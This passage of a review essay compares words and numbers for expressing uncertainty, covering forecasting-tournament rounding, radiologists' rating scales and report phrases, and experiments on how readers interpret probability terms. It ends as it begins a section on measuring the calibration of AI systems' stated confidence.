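Rounding did not hurt every kind of forecast. Friedman and colleagues repeated the test in each of seven equal categories of the probability scale. Superforecasters lost accuracy in every category, with average losses ranging from 1.8% around even chances to 85.8% in the top and bottom categories. Among all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts (14% and below, 86% and above) worsened the mean score by 3.4% but slightly improved the median. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding those forecasts improved the mean by 1.1% and the median by 7.5%.

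This gives some support to the idea that vague categories offset experts' overconfidence. Rounding an overconfident 99% down to 93% reduces the scoring penalty when the event doesn't happen. But the benefit appeared only at the extremes, and recalibration could provide it too.

Easy questions don't explain the overall result. Friedman and colleagues separated out 109,240 forecasts as easy because they were at most 5% or at least 95% and were made within two weeks of a question's closing date. They divided the remaining forecasts into three equal groups by how far ahead they were made, and the findings were generally consistent across all the groups.

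They also estimated how many categories each question could support by finding the smallest number of equal categories at which the median loss was no longer statistically detectable. This number averaged 6.1 over 375 questions. It was more than seven on 42% of them, and on the other 58% seven categories caused no detectable loss. The test is deliberately conservative, since a loss can exist without being detected.

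The same calculation for individuals gave an average of 11.3 categories for superforecasters. The study's regression model estimates about 3.6 for an otherwise average man who was not a superforecaster. Part of that gap may reflect the amount of data, because a small loss is easier to detect in someone who has made many forecasts. Still, it is hard to argue from these results that every analyst's 71% differs meaningfully from his 74%. Most forecasts did not claim such precision, since about three-quarters were multiples of 5 percentage points.

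Training and teamwork each added roughly half a category, with forecasting skill held constant. Numeracy, education and four measures of reasoning ability or thinking style made no detectable difference. Friedman and colleagues conclude that Kent's "poets" could learn to give useful numbers too. But the analysis covered only volunteers who made at least 25 percentage forecasts about world events in a year, so it probably included few people strongly opposed to using numbers.

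Friedman and colleagues caution that the participants were volunteers and that the tournament didn't randomise the response format. Nobody wrote "likely" or "moderate confidence"; a computer applied the categories afterwards. They reply that an analyst has to decide roughly where a judgement falls on the number line before choosing an official term, and that nobody can score "high confidence" without knowing whether it means 70% or 90%. This justifies rounding as a way to measure how much information the numbers contain, but it doesn't show whether people who have to give a number think about the question differently from people who have to choose a word.

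Rounding to midpoints also adds one specific decoding error to the coarsening loss. It says little about the errors that real readers make.

The questions were also narrow in scope. The average forecast was made 76 days before the question closed, so the results don't extend to predictions several years ahead. All the questions were about the future, whereas a radiologist or threat analyst often has to judge what is already true. Friedman and colleagues expect finer distinctions to be easier for such judgements, because the facts can no longer change, but they had no data to test this.

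### Radiologists' rating scales

Radiology offers evidence about experts' judgements of present facts. To compare imaging methods, researchers ask radiologists to rate cases whose diagnoses the researchers already know. They then calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of diseased cases caught against the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged as the cut-off for flagging a case changes. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether radiologists should rate cases on a scale of about five points or about a hundred.

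In 1992, Rockette and colleagues compared a short confidence scale with a finer one and found no statistically significant difference in the area under the curve, according to *Quasi-Continuous and Discrete Confidence Rating Scales for Observer Performance Studies* (Hadjiiski, Chan and colleagues, 2007). They still suggested that the finer scale could be more reliable, because readers who use only a few points on a short scale can leave too little data to fit a curve.

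*Selection of a Rating Scale in Receiver Operating Characteristic Studies* (Rockette and Gur, 2008) looks more closely at what the extra points add. It reanalyzes an earlier study in which readers looked for abdominal masses in 95 cases using a 5-point and a 101-point scale. The reanalysis paired every normal case with every abnormal one, which gave 10,830 pairs across five readers, and checked whether the reader had rated the abnormal case higher.

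On the 5-point scale, 1,222 pairs were tied. On the 101-point scale, the readers put 790 of these in the right order and 312 in the wrong order, and left 120 tied. Of the pairs they separated, 72% were in the right order, compared with the roughly half expected if the finer distinctions had been noise, so the readers knew something that the 5-point scale did not capture.

The 101-point scale improved overall performance only slightly. Counting a tie as half, the pooled AUROC was 0.869 on the 5-point scale and 0.886 on the 101-point scale. Only 11% of the pairs were tied on the 5-point scale, which limited the possible improvement. Some of the gain from breaking ties was also offset because readers ordered other pairs inconsistently between the two scales. On the 101-point scale, they reversed 341 pairs that they had ordered correctly on the 5-point scale and corrected 327 that they had ordered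 wrongly. Adding detail to a rating can't reverse an order, so these changes show that the readers' judgements had shifted.

In the same data, the range of numbers behind a label varied between radiologists. Rockette and Gur list the ratings on the 101-point scale that corresponded to each of the five labels. A rating of 40 fell under label 2 for one radiologist and label 3 for the other four. The top label started at 84 for one radiologist and 95 for another. Even someone who knew the average meaning of "4" would therefore have misread some of these radiologists.

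Simulations support the finer scale if the underlying judgement is continuous. Wagner, Beiden and Metz (2001) simulated continuous judgements and found that sorting them into five categories could make estimates of performance less precise. A study then needs more readers or cases to detect the same difference, which affects the researcher more than the patient. Nishikawa, Jiang and Metz (2010), in *Rating scales for observer performance studies*, found a similar pattern with real readers. BI-RADS categories and a 9-point scale gave similar areas under the ROC curve, but the confidence intervals were substantially narrower with the 9-point scale. Two of the radiologists had used only BI-RADS categories 0, 1 and 2, in effect a three-point scale.

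Hadjiiski and colleagues tested how much it matters where the boundaries between rating categories are placed. Ten radiologists had used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate how likely breast masses were to be malignant, with and without computer-aided diagnosis, software that gives the radiologist a second assessment. The researchers grouped these ratings into fewer categories and measured again how much the software had helped.

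| Scale | AUROC without CAD | AUROC with CAD | *p*-value for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 101 points | 0.787 | 0.843 | 0.005 |
| 6 even categories | 0.787 | 0.847 | 0.008 |
| 5 uneven BI-RADS categories | 0.769 | 0.806 | 0.23 |
| 7 BI-RADS categories | 0.782 | 0.843 | 0.009 |

Six evenly spaced categories preserved the result almost perfectly. The uneven five-category version, which followed an experienced radiologist's definition of BI-RADS, put every rating from 3 to 70 into one category and all higher ratings into another. The software's benefit shrank and was no longer statistically significant. A different five-category version put all ratings from 3 to 94 together. The curve-fitting failed for two radiologists, and for a third it produced an area under the curve of 0.953, compared with 0.828 from the original ratings. Splitting that wide category into three, as in the seven-category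 version, solved the problem.

The ten radiologists in the study also assigned BI-RADS categories themselves, which allows an unusually direct check on recoding. With these categories, the area under the curve rose from 0.770 without the software to 0.851 with it. That gain was larger than the one found with the original numbers and more than twice the one found with the uneven recoding. Evidently, the labels a computer derives from a radiologist's numbers are not always the ones the radiologist would choose. The same could be true of the tournament, where Friedman and colleagues had only the derived labels.

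The most favourable evidence for coarse ratings comes from mammography screening, where radiologists decide whether to call a woman back for more tests. In *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists read 155 examinations using both a yes-or-no recall decision and a rating from 0 to 100. For each radiologist, they compared the sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) of the yes-or-no decisions with the sensitivity at the same false-alarm rate on the ROC curve from the ratings.

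Four radiologists did better with the finer scale, four did better with the binary one, and one did equally well with both. The average difference in sensitivity was 0.016, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.021 to 0.063. The study found no systematic advantage for either format, but the average difference could still be as large as about 6 percentage points in one direction. The intervals for individual radiologists were about 20 percentage points wide.

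One explanation is that some visual judgements are close to binary. Gur, Rockette and Bandos (2007), in *Binary and non binary detection tasks*, argue that radiologists are typically more than 89% confident when they see an abnormality and less than 11% confident when they don't. Ratings in between may reflect how subtle the abnormality looks rather than how sure the radiologists are that they saw it. If so, asking for 101 levels may mostly add noise, and Rockette and Gur accept that a finer scale can increase the variance when the judgement is binary.

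The argument fits detection better than diagnosis, because a radiologist who has seen a mass may still be quite uncertain whether it is malignant. But the abdominal study, where extra points recovered correct distinctions, suggests that even a detection task need not be binary.

Laboratory ratings may also not correspond to anything a radiologist does at work. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, a paper on CT scans of the colon, researchers often use scales from 1 to 100 because they suit the statistics. If those scores don't correspond to clinical categories, the points on the resulting curve don't represent decisions anyone would make about a patient. A fine scale can then look better in an experiment without helping a doctor.

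### Why rankings hide losses in probability

The radiology studies found small differences between scales, while the tournament found some very large ones. Much of this contrast comes from how they scored the ratings. The radiology studies used AUROC, which depends only on the order of the ratings, while the tournament used the Brier score, which depends on their values.

*Ratings Paradigm*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a clinical study in which a reader sorted 60 healthy and 50 diseased cases into five ratings. According to the chapter, these ratings are ordered labels, so replacing 1 to 5 with A to E would leave the ROC curve unchanged. The counts also show how often cases with each rating were diseased, which the order of the labels does not.

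| Rating | Healthy cases | Diseased cases | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 14% |
| 2 | 19 | 6 | 24% |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 38% |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 86% |
| 5 | 1 | 22 | 96% |

The AUROC is 0.861. If a report replaced the five ratings with the observed shares in the last column, its Brier score on these cases would be 0.133. If it used 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% instead, the AUROC would still be 0.861, but the Brier score would be 0.421, which is worse than the 0.25 for giving 50% every time.

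Rounding can have the same effect. Suppose a forecaster's claims are calibrated, with half at 98% and half at 2%. Replacing these values with 75% and 25%, as the two-category test does, keeps the claims in the same order, so AUROC remains 0.98. The Brier score rises from 0.0196 to 0.0725, an increase of 270%. The whole increase is decoding error from using the category midpoints, because the two categories still perfectly separate the 98% claims from the 2% claims.

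A finding that five categories rank cases nearly as well as a hundred is therefore useful for deciding which scan to read first, but it doesn't show that a doctor can work out the chance of cancer from the category. A rating of 63 on a 0-to-100 scale doesn't necessarily mean a 63% chance of cancer either. *Ratings Paradigm* warns against averaging such ratings or assuming that two readers use them the same way. Anyone who wants to treat the ratings as probabilities would first have to check them against outcomes.

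### Phrases in radiology reports

In everyday reports, radiologists usually write phrases such as "likely" or "may represent" instead of numerical probabilities. An evaluator has to decide what probability each phrase means before checking whether the phrases are calibrated.

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) treats each certainty phrase as a distribution over probabilities instead of a single value. "Likely", for example, can put some weight on 70% and some on 90%. The distribution can come from a survey of what people take the phrase to mean. The evaluator then divides each finding among the probabilities its phrase covers, and compares each probability with the share of findings assigned to it that turned out to be true.

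As a simplified example, suppose "likely" means a probability of 90% or 70%, with equal weight on each, and "may represent" means 70% or 50%, also weighted equally. A radiologist uses each phrase for 100 findings, and 90 of the "likely" findings and 60 of the "may represent" findings prove correct.

| Probability | Findings from "likely" | Findings from "may represent" | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
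| 90% | 45 true out of 50 | none | 90% |
| 70% | 45 true out of 50 | 30 true out of 50 | 75% |
| 50% | none | 30 true out of 50 | 60% |

The observed rates match or exceed the stated probabilities, so this radiologist is underconfident. The average gap, weighted by the number of findings, is 5 percentage points. The method then searches for changes in phrase use that would narrow the gap. It might recommend a stronger phrase for some of the findings that the radiologist now describes with "may represent".

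When Wang and colleagues applied their method to radiologists' reports, they found that the radiologists were underconfident about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about infection. General advice to sound more confident would have improved calibration for atelectasis but worsened it for infection, so the recommendations have to be specific to the diagnosis. The results also imply that the same phrase corresponded to different observed probabilities for different diagnoses.

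Changing phrases in this way can correct calibration, but it can't separate true findings from false ones that the radiologist described identically. The result also depends on the distributions the evaluator starts with. If referring doctors understand a phrase differently from the people surveyed, a report that passes the test may still mislead them.

The strongest clinical evidence for labels comes from a hospital in Bangkok. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) covers 983 CT reports on adults with suspected appendicitis. Thirty-nine radiologists wrote the reports as part of their ordinary work between August 2021 and July 2025. The final diagnosis was appendicitis in 393 patients, or 40%.

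One of the researchers, who didn't know the outcomes, sorted the reports by their wording. "Normal appendix" counted as negative, "cannot be excluded", "possible" and "probable" as indeterminate, and "likely" and "consistent with appendicitis" as positive. US intelligence analysts have to treat "likely" and "probable" as synonyms, so it wouldn't be safe to assume that either profession's definitions apply in the other.

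The researchers then gave the 152 indeterminate reports to two other radiologists, who read the text without looking at the scans. They judged whether the original radiologist had meant a likelihood of appendicitis below 10%, between 10% and 90%, or above 90%. A report changed category only if both agreed.

| Category | Original reports | Appendicitis rate | After rereading | Appendicitis rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
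| Negative | 479 | 0.8% | 512 | 1.0% |
| Indeterminate | 152 | 35.5% | 119 | 44.5% |
| Positive | 352 | 95.2% | 352 | 95.2% |

Rereading the reports cut the share classed as indeterminate from 15.5% to 12.0%. All 33 reports that changed category moved to negative, and the counts imply that only one of those patients had appendicitis. The original radiologists apparently knew more than their wording conveyed, and a colleague could infer this from the rest of the report. After rereading, the outcome rates for all three labels fell within the ranges the two radiologists had used.

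Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues suggest that vague wording may also have led to unnecessary surgery, but their comparison can't show that clearer wording would have prevented operations. They point out that 61.3% of patients with indeterminate reports had an operation for presumed appendicitis, compared with 3.1% of those with negative reports. These percentages describe the groups after rereading, so the 61.3% applies to patients whose reports stayed indeterminate. The 33 patients whose wording had been misleading are in the negative group, where only 16 out of 512 had surgery.

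The study also tested labels assigned by fixed rules. The researchers sorted the same patients into four categories using the diameter of the appendix and three signs of inflammation. With a 6 mm diameter cut-off, 46.1% of the cases landed in the two middle categories, "possible" and "probable". A 7 mm cut-off reduced that to 27.9%, still about twice the share that the radiologists had left indeterminate.

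Assuming a reader knows the true rate for every category, the published counts give a Brier score of 0.056 for the original reports and 0.051 after rereading, but 0.088 for the 6 mm rules and 0.083 for the 7 mm rules. The radiologists' three labels were more informative than the rules' four because a radiologist could weigh details that the rules ignored. However, the rules were at some disadvantage because the researchers took most of the findings from the written reports and counted any sign of inflammation that a report didn't mention as absent.

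Earlier work on certainty scales is less encouraging. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues prefer three levels because the studies they cite found that people varied widely in how they interpreted and grouped the middle levels of five-level scales. BI-RADS is a more favourable precedent, since cancer rates rise from category 4A to 4C. In past studies of CT for appendicitis, about 2% to 15% of reports were indeterminate, and up to a third of those patients had the disease.

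The Bangkok results come from one hospital, and the researchers left out reports in which the radiologist couldn't see the appendix, which removed some of the hardest cases. They took the final diagnosis from pathology for patients who had surgery and from the doctors' conclusions at discharge for the others. Those doctors had presumably read the CT report, which could make its label look more accurate than it was.

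The study didn't ask the radiologists for numbers, so it can't compare a numerical format with the labels. A surgeon who reads "indeterminate" knows only that the likelihood of appendicitis is between 10% and 90%. Under the 7 mm rules, 19.4% of the "possible" cases and 76.2% of the "probable" ones were appendicitis, so even a crude scheme could separate uncertain patients into groups with very different risks. The radiologists might have been able to do the same for the 119 patients they labelled "indeterminate".

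## Experiments on how people read words and numbers

The tournament study rounded each forecast to the middle of its official category, as if every reader took the category's phrase to mean that exact probability. To find out how people actually interpret these phrases, researchers usually show them a phrase and ask what probability it conveys.

### How widely readings differ

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of laypeople who read about health risks in English. The table shows some of the phrases covered. Only four of the studies reported the range of individual answers.

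| Phrase | Pooled average | Averages in different samples | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| Uncommon | 18% | 13–23% | 0–90% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% |
| Probable | 70% | 66–74% | 20–100% |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |

Individual answers vary much more than the averages do. For "probable", the averages differ by at most 8 percentage points, while individual answers range from 20% to 100%. Some of the extreme answers may be careless. Still, one patient could think a "rare" side effect is more likely than another patient thinks a "common" one is.

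In *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) pooled 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018. People's average interpretations of the 35 phrases rose fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", and the researchers cautiously describe the set as a common lexicon. But for 29 of the phrases, results differed between studies by more than chance would explain. The 7% average for "impossible" means some people don't take even that word literally. Eleven of the studies used students and only one used patients.

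People agree more on the order of probability phrases than on the numbers they stand for. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers. With a fixed set of phrases, readers could therefore tell which claims are rated more likely and still get the probabilities badly wrong.

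*Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, another systematic review, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It identifies five terms that laypeople and health professionals interpreted reliably, and builds a visual risk scale from them. However, it selected terms whose interpretations were consistent across studies, and the figures for "probable" show that individuals can disagree widely even when the average is stable.

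According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews have found that each person uses a phrase in much the same way over time, although other studies dispute this because context changes how people read it. If so, a doctor who has worked with the same radiologist for years might learn what she means by "likely", but a patient who reads only one report can't.

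Doctors also disagree with one another about how much certainty a phrase expresses. *Communication in radiology* (da Silva, Mendes and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2003 Khorasani and colleagues asked radiologists and referring doctors to rank 15 phrases from radiology reports by certainty and found poor agreement. Da Silva and colleagues ran a similar test at a cancer centre in São Paulo, asking 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors to rank ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour of it). Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.10 and 0.35.

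The two groups' averages were nevertheless close. "Suggestive" averaged 7.80 among radiologists and 7.59 among referring doctors. Rankings varied mainly between individuals. Radiologists placed "compatible" everywhere from 1 to 10, although its average was 9.21. Anyone who put it at 1 may have read the scale backwards, but that mistake would barely move a mid-scale term like "indeterminate", which radiologists also ranked everywhere from 1 to 10.

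In *Interpretive differences between patients and radiologists regarding the diagnostic confidence* (2017), radiologists consistently chose "diagnostic for metastatic disease" as the phrase conveying the highest likelihood of metastatic disease, but patients ranked it third. Both groups ranked "cannot exclude cancer" lowest.

### Printing the range beside the phrase

An organisation that wants to keep using probability phrases can tell readers what they mean. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, describe an experiment in which Budescu and colleagues (2009) tested two ways of doing this with sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In the IPCC's lexicon, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%.

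One group of participants got no guide, another could consult the panel's translation table at any time, and a third saw the numerical range beside the phrase in each sentence. All of them gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of what each phrase meant. The third group's estimates agreed best with the official meanings. Its members gave narrower ranges, and their typical answers shifted less towards the middle of the scale.

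Later studies repeated the result in 24 countries and 17 languages. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested four ways of presenting the ranges from ICD 203, the US intelligence directive, with 924 people. Printing the range in the text again worked better. In *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel (2022) cite a test of the IPCC lexicon in which bracketed ranges raised agreement from 28% to 54%, but nearly half the readings were still wrong.

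None of these experiments included a group that saw numbers without words, so they couldn't show whether the words were useful. Mandel and Irwin included such a group in an experiment with 1,202 American and Canadian adults. Participants were first introduced to NATO's lexicon, in which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. They then read a fictional intelligence assessment about 1,000 displaced civilians. In one version, it was "likely" that half of them would survive. A second version included the range after the word, and a third gave only the range. Other participants read forecasts that used "unlikely" instead, or that were about half the civilians dying. Everyone estimated the probability that the analyst had in mind.

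| | Word only | Word and range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate within the official range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Average distance from the middle of the range | 20.6 points | 14.1 points | 15.0 points |
| Participants who answered exactly 50% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 2.6% |

Adding the word to the range did not significantly change agreement. Without the range, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, even though participants had just seen the lexicon.

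The scenario may have exaggerated this result. It asked for the probability that *half* the civilians would survive, which could easily have led readers who saw no other number to answer 50%. Mandel and Irwin didn't test this explanation, but when they repeated the analysis without anyone who had answered between 49% and 51%, words still produced worse agreement than either of the other formats.

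These readings imply a minimum for the decoding error defined earlier. If analysts' true probabilities are spread evenly over a 30-point band, the coarsening loss is 0.3²/12, or 0.0075. An average distance of 20.6 points from the middle implies a decoding error of at least 0.206², or about 0.042, more than five times as large. For the range alone, the decoding error is at least 0.0225, three times the coarsening loss. About three in ten participants gave a best estimate outside a range that was on screen as they answered. Some of them were probably not paying attention, since about 19% of participants gave a best estimate outside their own lowest and highest values. The experiment didn't include single numbers such as 75%, which would have left less to interpret.

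Mandel and Irwin also removed the numbers from the lexicon for half the people who saw only words in the assessment. This had no detectable effect on their best estimates, but it reduced the share of their lowest-to-highest range that overlapped with the official range from 40% to 33%. A definition at the front of a report is therefore a weak remedy. Only about half the participants chose to look at the lexicon again before answering. Those in the word-only group who looked again agreed with it better, but still did worse than people who saw the numbers in the assessment.

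Better definitions of probability phrases help somewhat. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built lexicons from evidence about how people use these phrases. Readers understood these lexicons better than the official ones of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. According to Dhami and Mandel, agreement with such lexicons is still far from complete.

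### Surgeons, patients and very small risks

Lexicons are hardest to write for small probabilities. European rules for drug leaflets define a "rare" side effect as one that affects 0.01% to 0.1% of patients, but laypeople in the studies reviewed by Andreadis and colleagues took the word to mean 10% on average, which is at least a hundred times too high. The rules define "common" as 1% to 10%, but laypeople read it as 59%.

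Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks Is Unlikely to Exist*, set out to write a better lexicon for communicating risk in ear, nose and throat surgery. They first asked 49 surgeons in advanced training to list the phrases they used to describe risk to patients. The surgeons listed 84 phrases, 56 of which appeared on only one surgeon's list. The most common was "rare", which 33 surgeons listed.

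Next, 44 surgeons and 60 laypeople gave numerical meanings for the ten most common phrases. The laypeople gave higher estimates for all ten and wider ranges for the low-probability phrases. The typical layperson's range for "unlikely" spanned 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for the typical surgeon. A patient who hears a larger risk than the surgeon meant may turn down an operation she would otherwise accept. The surgeons skipped or gave unusable answers to 21% of the questions, compared with 9% for the laypeople, but the difference in how the two groups interpreted the phrases remained in several checks.

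Harris and colleagues took ten probabilities close to the surgeons' estimates, ranging from 0.01% to 60%, and asked laypeople to describe each with a phrase. They showed every probability as a percentage and a picture, and nearly all as a "1 in X" figure too. Of the 94 people whose answers they analysed, only 14 gave ten different phrases. Participants agreed most about a 0.5% risk, which 28% of them called "unlikely". US intelligence analysts may call a risk "unlikely" only if it is at least 20%, forty times higher. For a 20% risk, participants offered "likely" as often as "unlikely".

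Harris and colleagues had planned to test a new lexicon in a fourth study but dropped the plan. People might still be able to learn one, because 14 people did find ten distinct phrases and a hospital could teach an artificial scale. But patients would have to learn it before an operation and set aside their ordinary sense of the words. Six of the ten probabilities were 5% or lower, and the lowest was 0.01%. Ordinary vocabulary has few words for such differences, and serious decisions can depend on them.

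When a word's ordinary meaning doesn't match the intended number, printing the number beside it may not fully correct the reader's impression. Mandel and Irwin describe a 2016 study in which Knapp and colleagues told people about the risks of a cancer treatment. Some people read a word such as "common" together with "up to 1 in 10", while others read only the figure. Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who saw the word overestimated it far more. In Mandel and Irwin's own experiment, the word had no such effect, possibly because "likely" ordinarily means something near NATO's range, while "common" means far more than 10%.

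### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still lead people to act differently. "There is a small chance of cancer" draws attention to the possibility that the patient has cancer, while "Cancer is unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that she doesn't. Psychologists call this property directionality, which is positive if a phrase draws attention to the event happening and negative if it draws attention to the event not happening.

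Directionality matters because the right action depends on the decision threshold as well as the probability. In the ovarian tumour example, surgery was worthwhile above a risk of about 6%. At a risk of 10%, "cancer is unlikely" would be true but would suggest leaving the tumour alone, while "a small chance of cancer" would suggest the better choice. Official lexicons usually fix the direction of each term without regard to the decision. Dhami and Mandel note that they typically use negative terms for low and middling probabilities. An analyst following ICD 203 has to call a 40% chance of attack "unlikely" or "improbable", though most governments would want to prepare for it. Some researchers have proposed lexicons with only positive terms, but Dhami and Mandel warn that these can also bias decisions.

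Numbers, like words, can to some extent focus readers on an event happening or on it not happening. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) cites earlier findings that low percentages tend to focus readers on the event happening or be ambiguous. For example, "a 20% chance" of a large profit may sound like a reason to buy a stock if most stocks have a much lower chance.

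In the second of Collins and Mandel's two experiments, 601 people imagined consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser said the stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or had about a 25% or 75% chance of doing so. Participants rated how clearly the forecast communicated the probability, and how clearly it communicated a recommendation to invest or not.

People who saw "unlikely" rated the recommendation as clearer than the probability, while people who saw "25%" did the reverse. Both differences were about half a standard deviation. The differences were much smaller for the high forecasts, and the one for "likely" was not statistically significant. The paper contradicts itself on which format gave the clearer recommendation at low probabilities (numbers in one sentence of the results, words in the discussion), so the comparisons within each format are safer evidence.

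A doctor with thirty seconds to read a report may need to know what the radiologist would do, and "worrying" conveys that faster than "12%". A word like this works well when the writer knows the reader's options and how harmful each mistake would be.

Such advice is hazardous because it is implicit. The adviser in the experiment never told anyone whether to buy. A radiologist who writes "unlikely" may intend only to report a low probability, and the referring doctor may take it as advice not to investigate. Neither has stated how low the probability must be to justify that advice, so neither can check it. Collins and Mandel recommend giving the forecast as a number and making the case for any advice separately. The report would then keep the benefit of a clear recommendation, and a reader who faces different consequences could still reject it.

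### Who gets the credit when a forecast turns out right

Earlier experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark suggested that numbers protect a forecaster's credibility better than words do, although forecasters may prefer words because they think numbers will make them look foolish. When an event that a forecaster had called improbable happened anyway, people found the forecaster more credible if the forecast had been "20%" than if it had been "unlikely". The experiments covered only forecasts that seemed to have gone wrong.

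Collins and Mandel included forecasts that seemed to have gone right. In their first experiment, with 258 people, an adviser's forecasts about a stock were "unlikely", "likely", "about a 20% chance" and "about a 70% chance". Participants read that they had followed the forecast, buying the stock if the probability was high and not buying it if it was low. They then learned what the stock had done and rated the adviser's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

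When the forecast was low, the adviser who had used a number was more credible by 0.96 standard deviations if the stock rose, and the adviser who had said "unlikely" was more credible by 0.80 if it fell. For high forecasts, the format made no detectable difference. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, with differences of 0.80 and 0.46.

Directionality explains the reversal. "Unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets more credit if that advice works and more blame if it doesn't. The second experiment tested whether people had instead read "unlikely" as a lower probability than the number, and so as a bolder forecast. They read it as 48% on average, compared with the 25% in the numerical version. That is also far above the 18% average in the health studies, possibly because some participants gave the probability that the stock would *not* rise.

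In the same experiment, the distance between forecast and outcome predicted credibility, but this relationship almost vanished once Collins and Mandel accounted for whether a clear implied recommendation had proved right. People were judging the adviser by whether the apparent advice had worked, which a single outcome can't fairly establish. If a calibrated forecaster called 100 events with a 20% chance "unlikely", these results suggest that people would find the word more credible than the number about 80 times and less credible about 20 times. In medicine or security, those 20 cases are the most likely to lead to an inquiry.

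Participants in the experiments answered questions about one forecast by an imaginary adviser, so the results can't show how trust develops over many forecasts. Participants were also told what they had done with the advice, rather than deciding for themselves. Someone who would have bought the stock at a 20% chance might have judged the adviser differently.

### Readers who struggle with numbers

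A common objection to numerical confidence is that many people have low numeracy, meaning difficulty using basic numbers such as percentages. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of information about drug side effects, gives the objection some support. Depending on the study, between 9% and 50% of people who received a numerical probability could state it correctly afterwards.

Many people given numbers still got the probability wrong, but people given words were further off. For "common" side effects, their estimates were about 35 percentage points higher than those of people given numbers, and for "rare" ones they were about 10 points higher. A rare side effect affects at most 0.1% of patients, so an extra 10 points is a very large error.

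Low numeracy would justify using words only if people who struggle with numbers understood words better than numbers. Mandel and Irwin didn't test this directly, but their results show no sign of it. More numerate participants agreed better with NATO's lexicon, with correlations of about 0.2 on all three measures of agreement. Verbal reasoning was also correlated with agreement, though slightly less strongly. Among people who saw only words, those who seemed unable to attach any range of probabilities to them were no less numerate than the rest.

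Dhami and Mandel conclude from their wider review that words don't especially help less numerate readers, and that these readers can benefit from numbers. The health literature is less conclusive. Andreadis and colleagues couldn't assess the effect of numeracy because too few of the studies reported it, and they note that less numerate people may feel less comfortable with numerical risks. Such discomfort is a reason to explain numbers well, but it isn't evidence that words would inform these readers better.

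### False precision

In survey experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, found that participants who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read words, and more receptive to gathering further information. The experiments tested another objection to numbers, which is that they make a guess look rigorous, so a decision maker who reads "70%" might take a gamble that "likely" would not have encouraged.

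That is the opposite of what an illusion of rigour should produce. Seeing "70%" may remind readers of the other 30% in a way that "likely" doesn't. But the participants were answering a survey, not making decisions with real consequences. Greater caution also isn't always better, since a leader who waits for more information about an imminent attack may wait too long. The result therefore weakens the claim that numbers encourage recklessness, but it doesn't show that they improve decisions.

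The credibility research also gives little sign that numbers impress people unduly. Jenkins, Harris and Lark found no significant difference in credibility between forecasters who used words, single percentages or ranges when participants did not yet know the outcome.

Numbers caused more trouble for the people producing them than for the people reading them. When Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked professionals to estimate probabilities, those who had to answer in numbers were more overconfident than those who answered in words. The effect was strongest among the people whose judgements were already the worst. The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* also notes that intuitive numerical probabilities tend to be overconfident compared with actual outcomes. A reader who responds sensibly to a number can therefore still be misled, because the number itself may be overconfident.

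This is the best experimental support for the false-precision objection. It also limits what the tournament results can show, because the tournament volunteers had chosen to forecast in percentages. Professionals who are unused to numbers may do worse at first, though training may help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials.

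## Tests of the confidence AI systems state

An AI system can print "82%" whether or not anything supports the number, so only testing can show whether its probabilities are calibrated. Recent tests mostly look at verbalised confidence, the confidence a language model states in its output, in words or as a number.

The evaluator gives the model questions with known answers. The model answers each one and states its confidence that the answer is right, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong. Because the confidence refers to the model's own answer, two models reading the same scans could both be calibrated even if one usually stated 90% and the other 40%, as long as the answers given at those levels were right about 90% and 40% of the time.

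Many of these tests report the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. Each bin *m* counts in proportion to its share of the *N* answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

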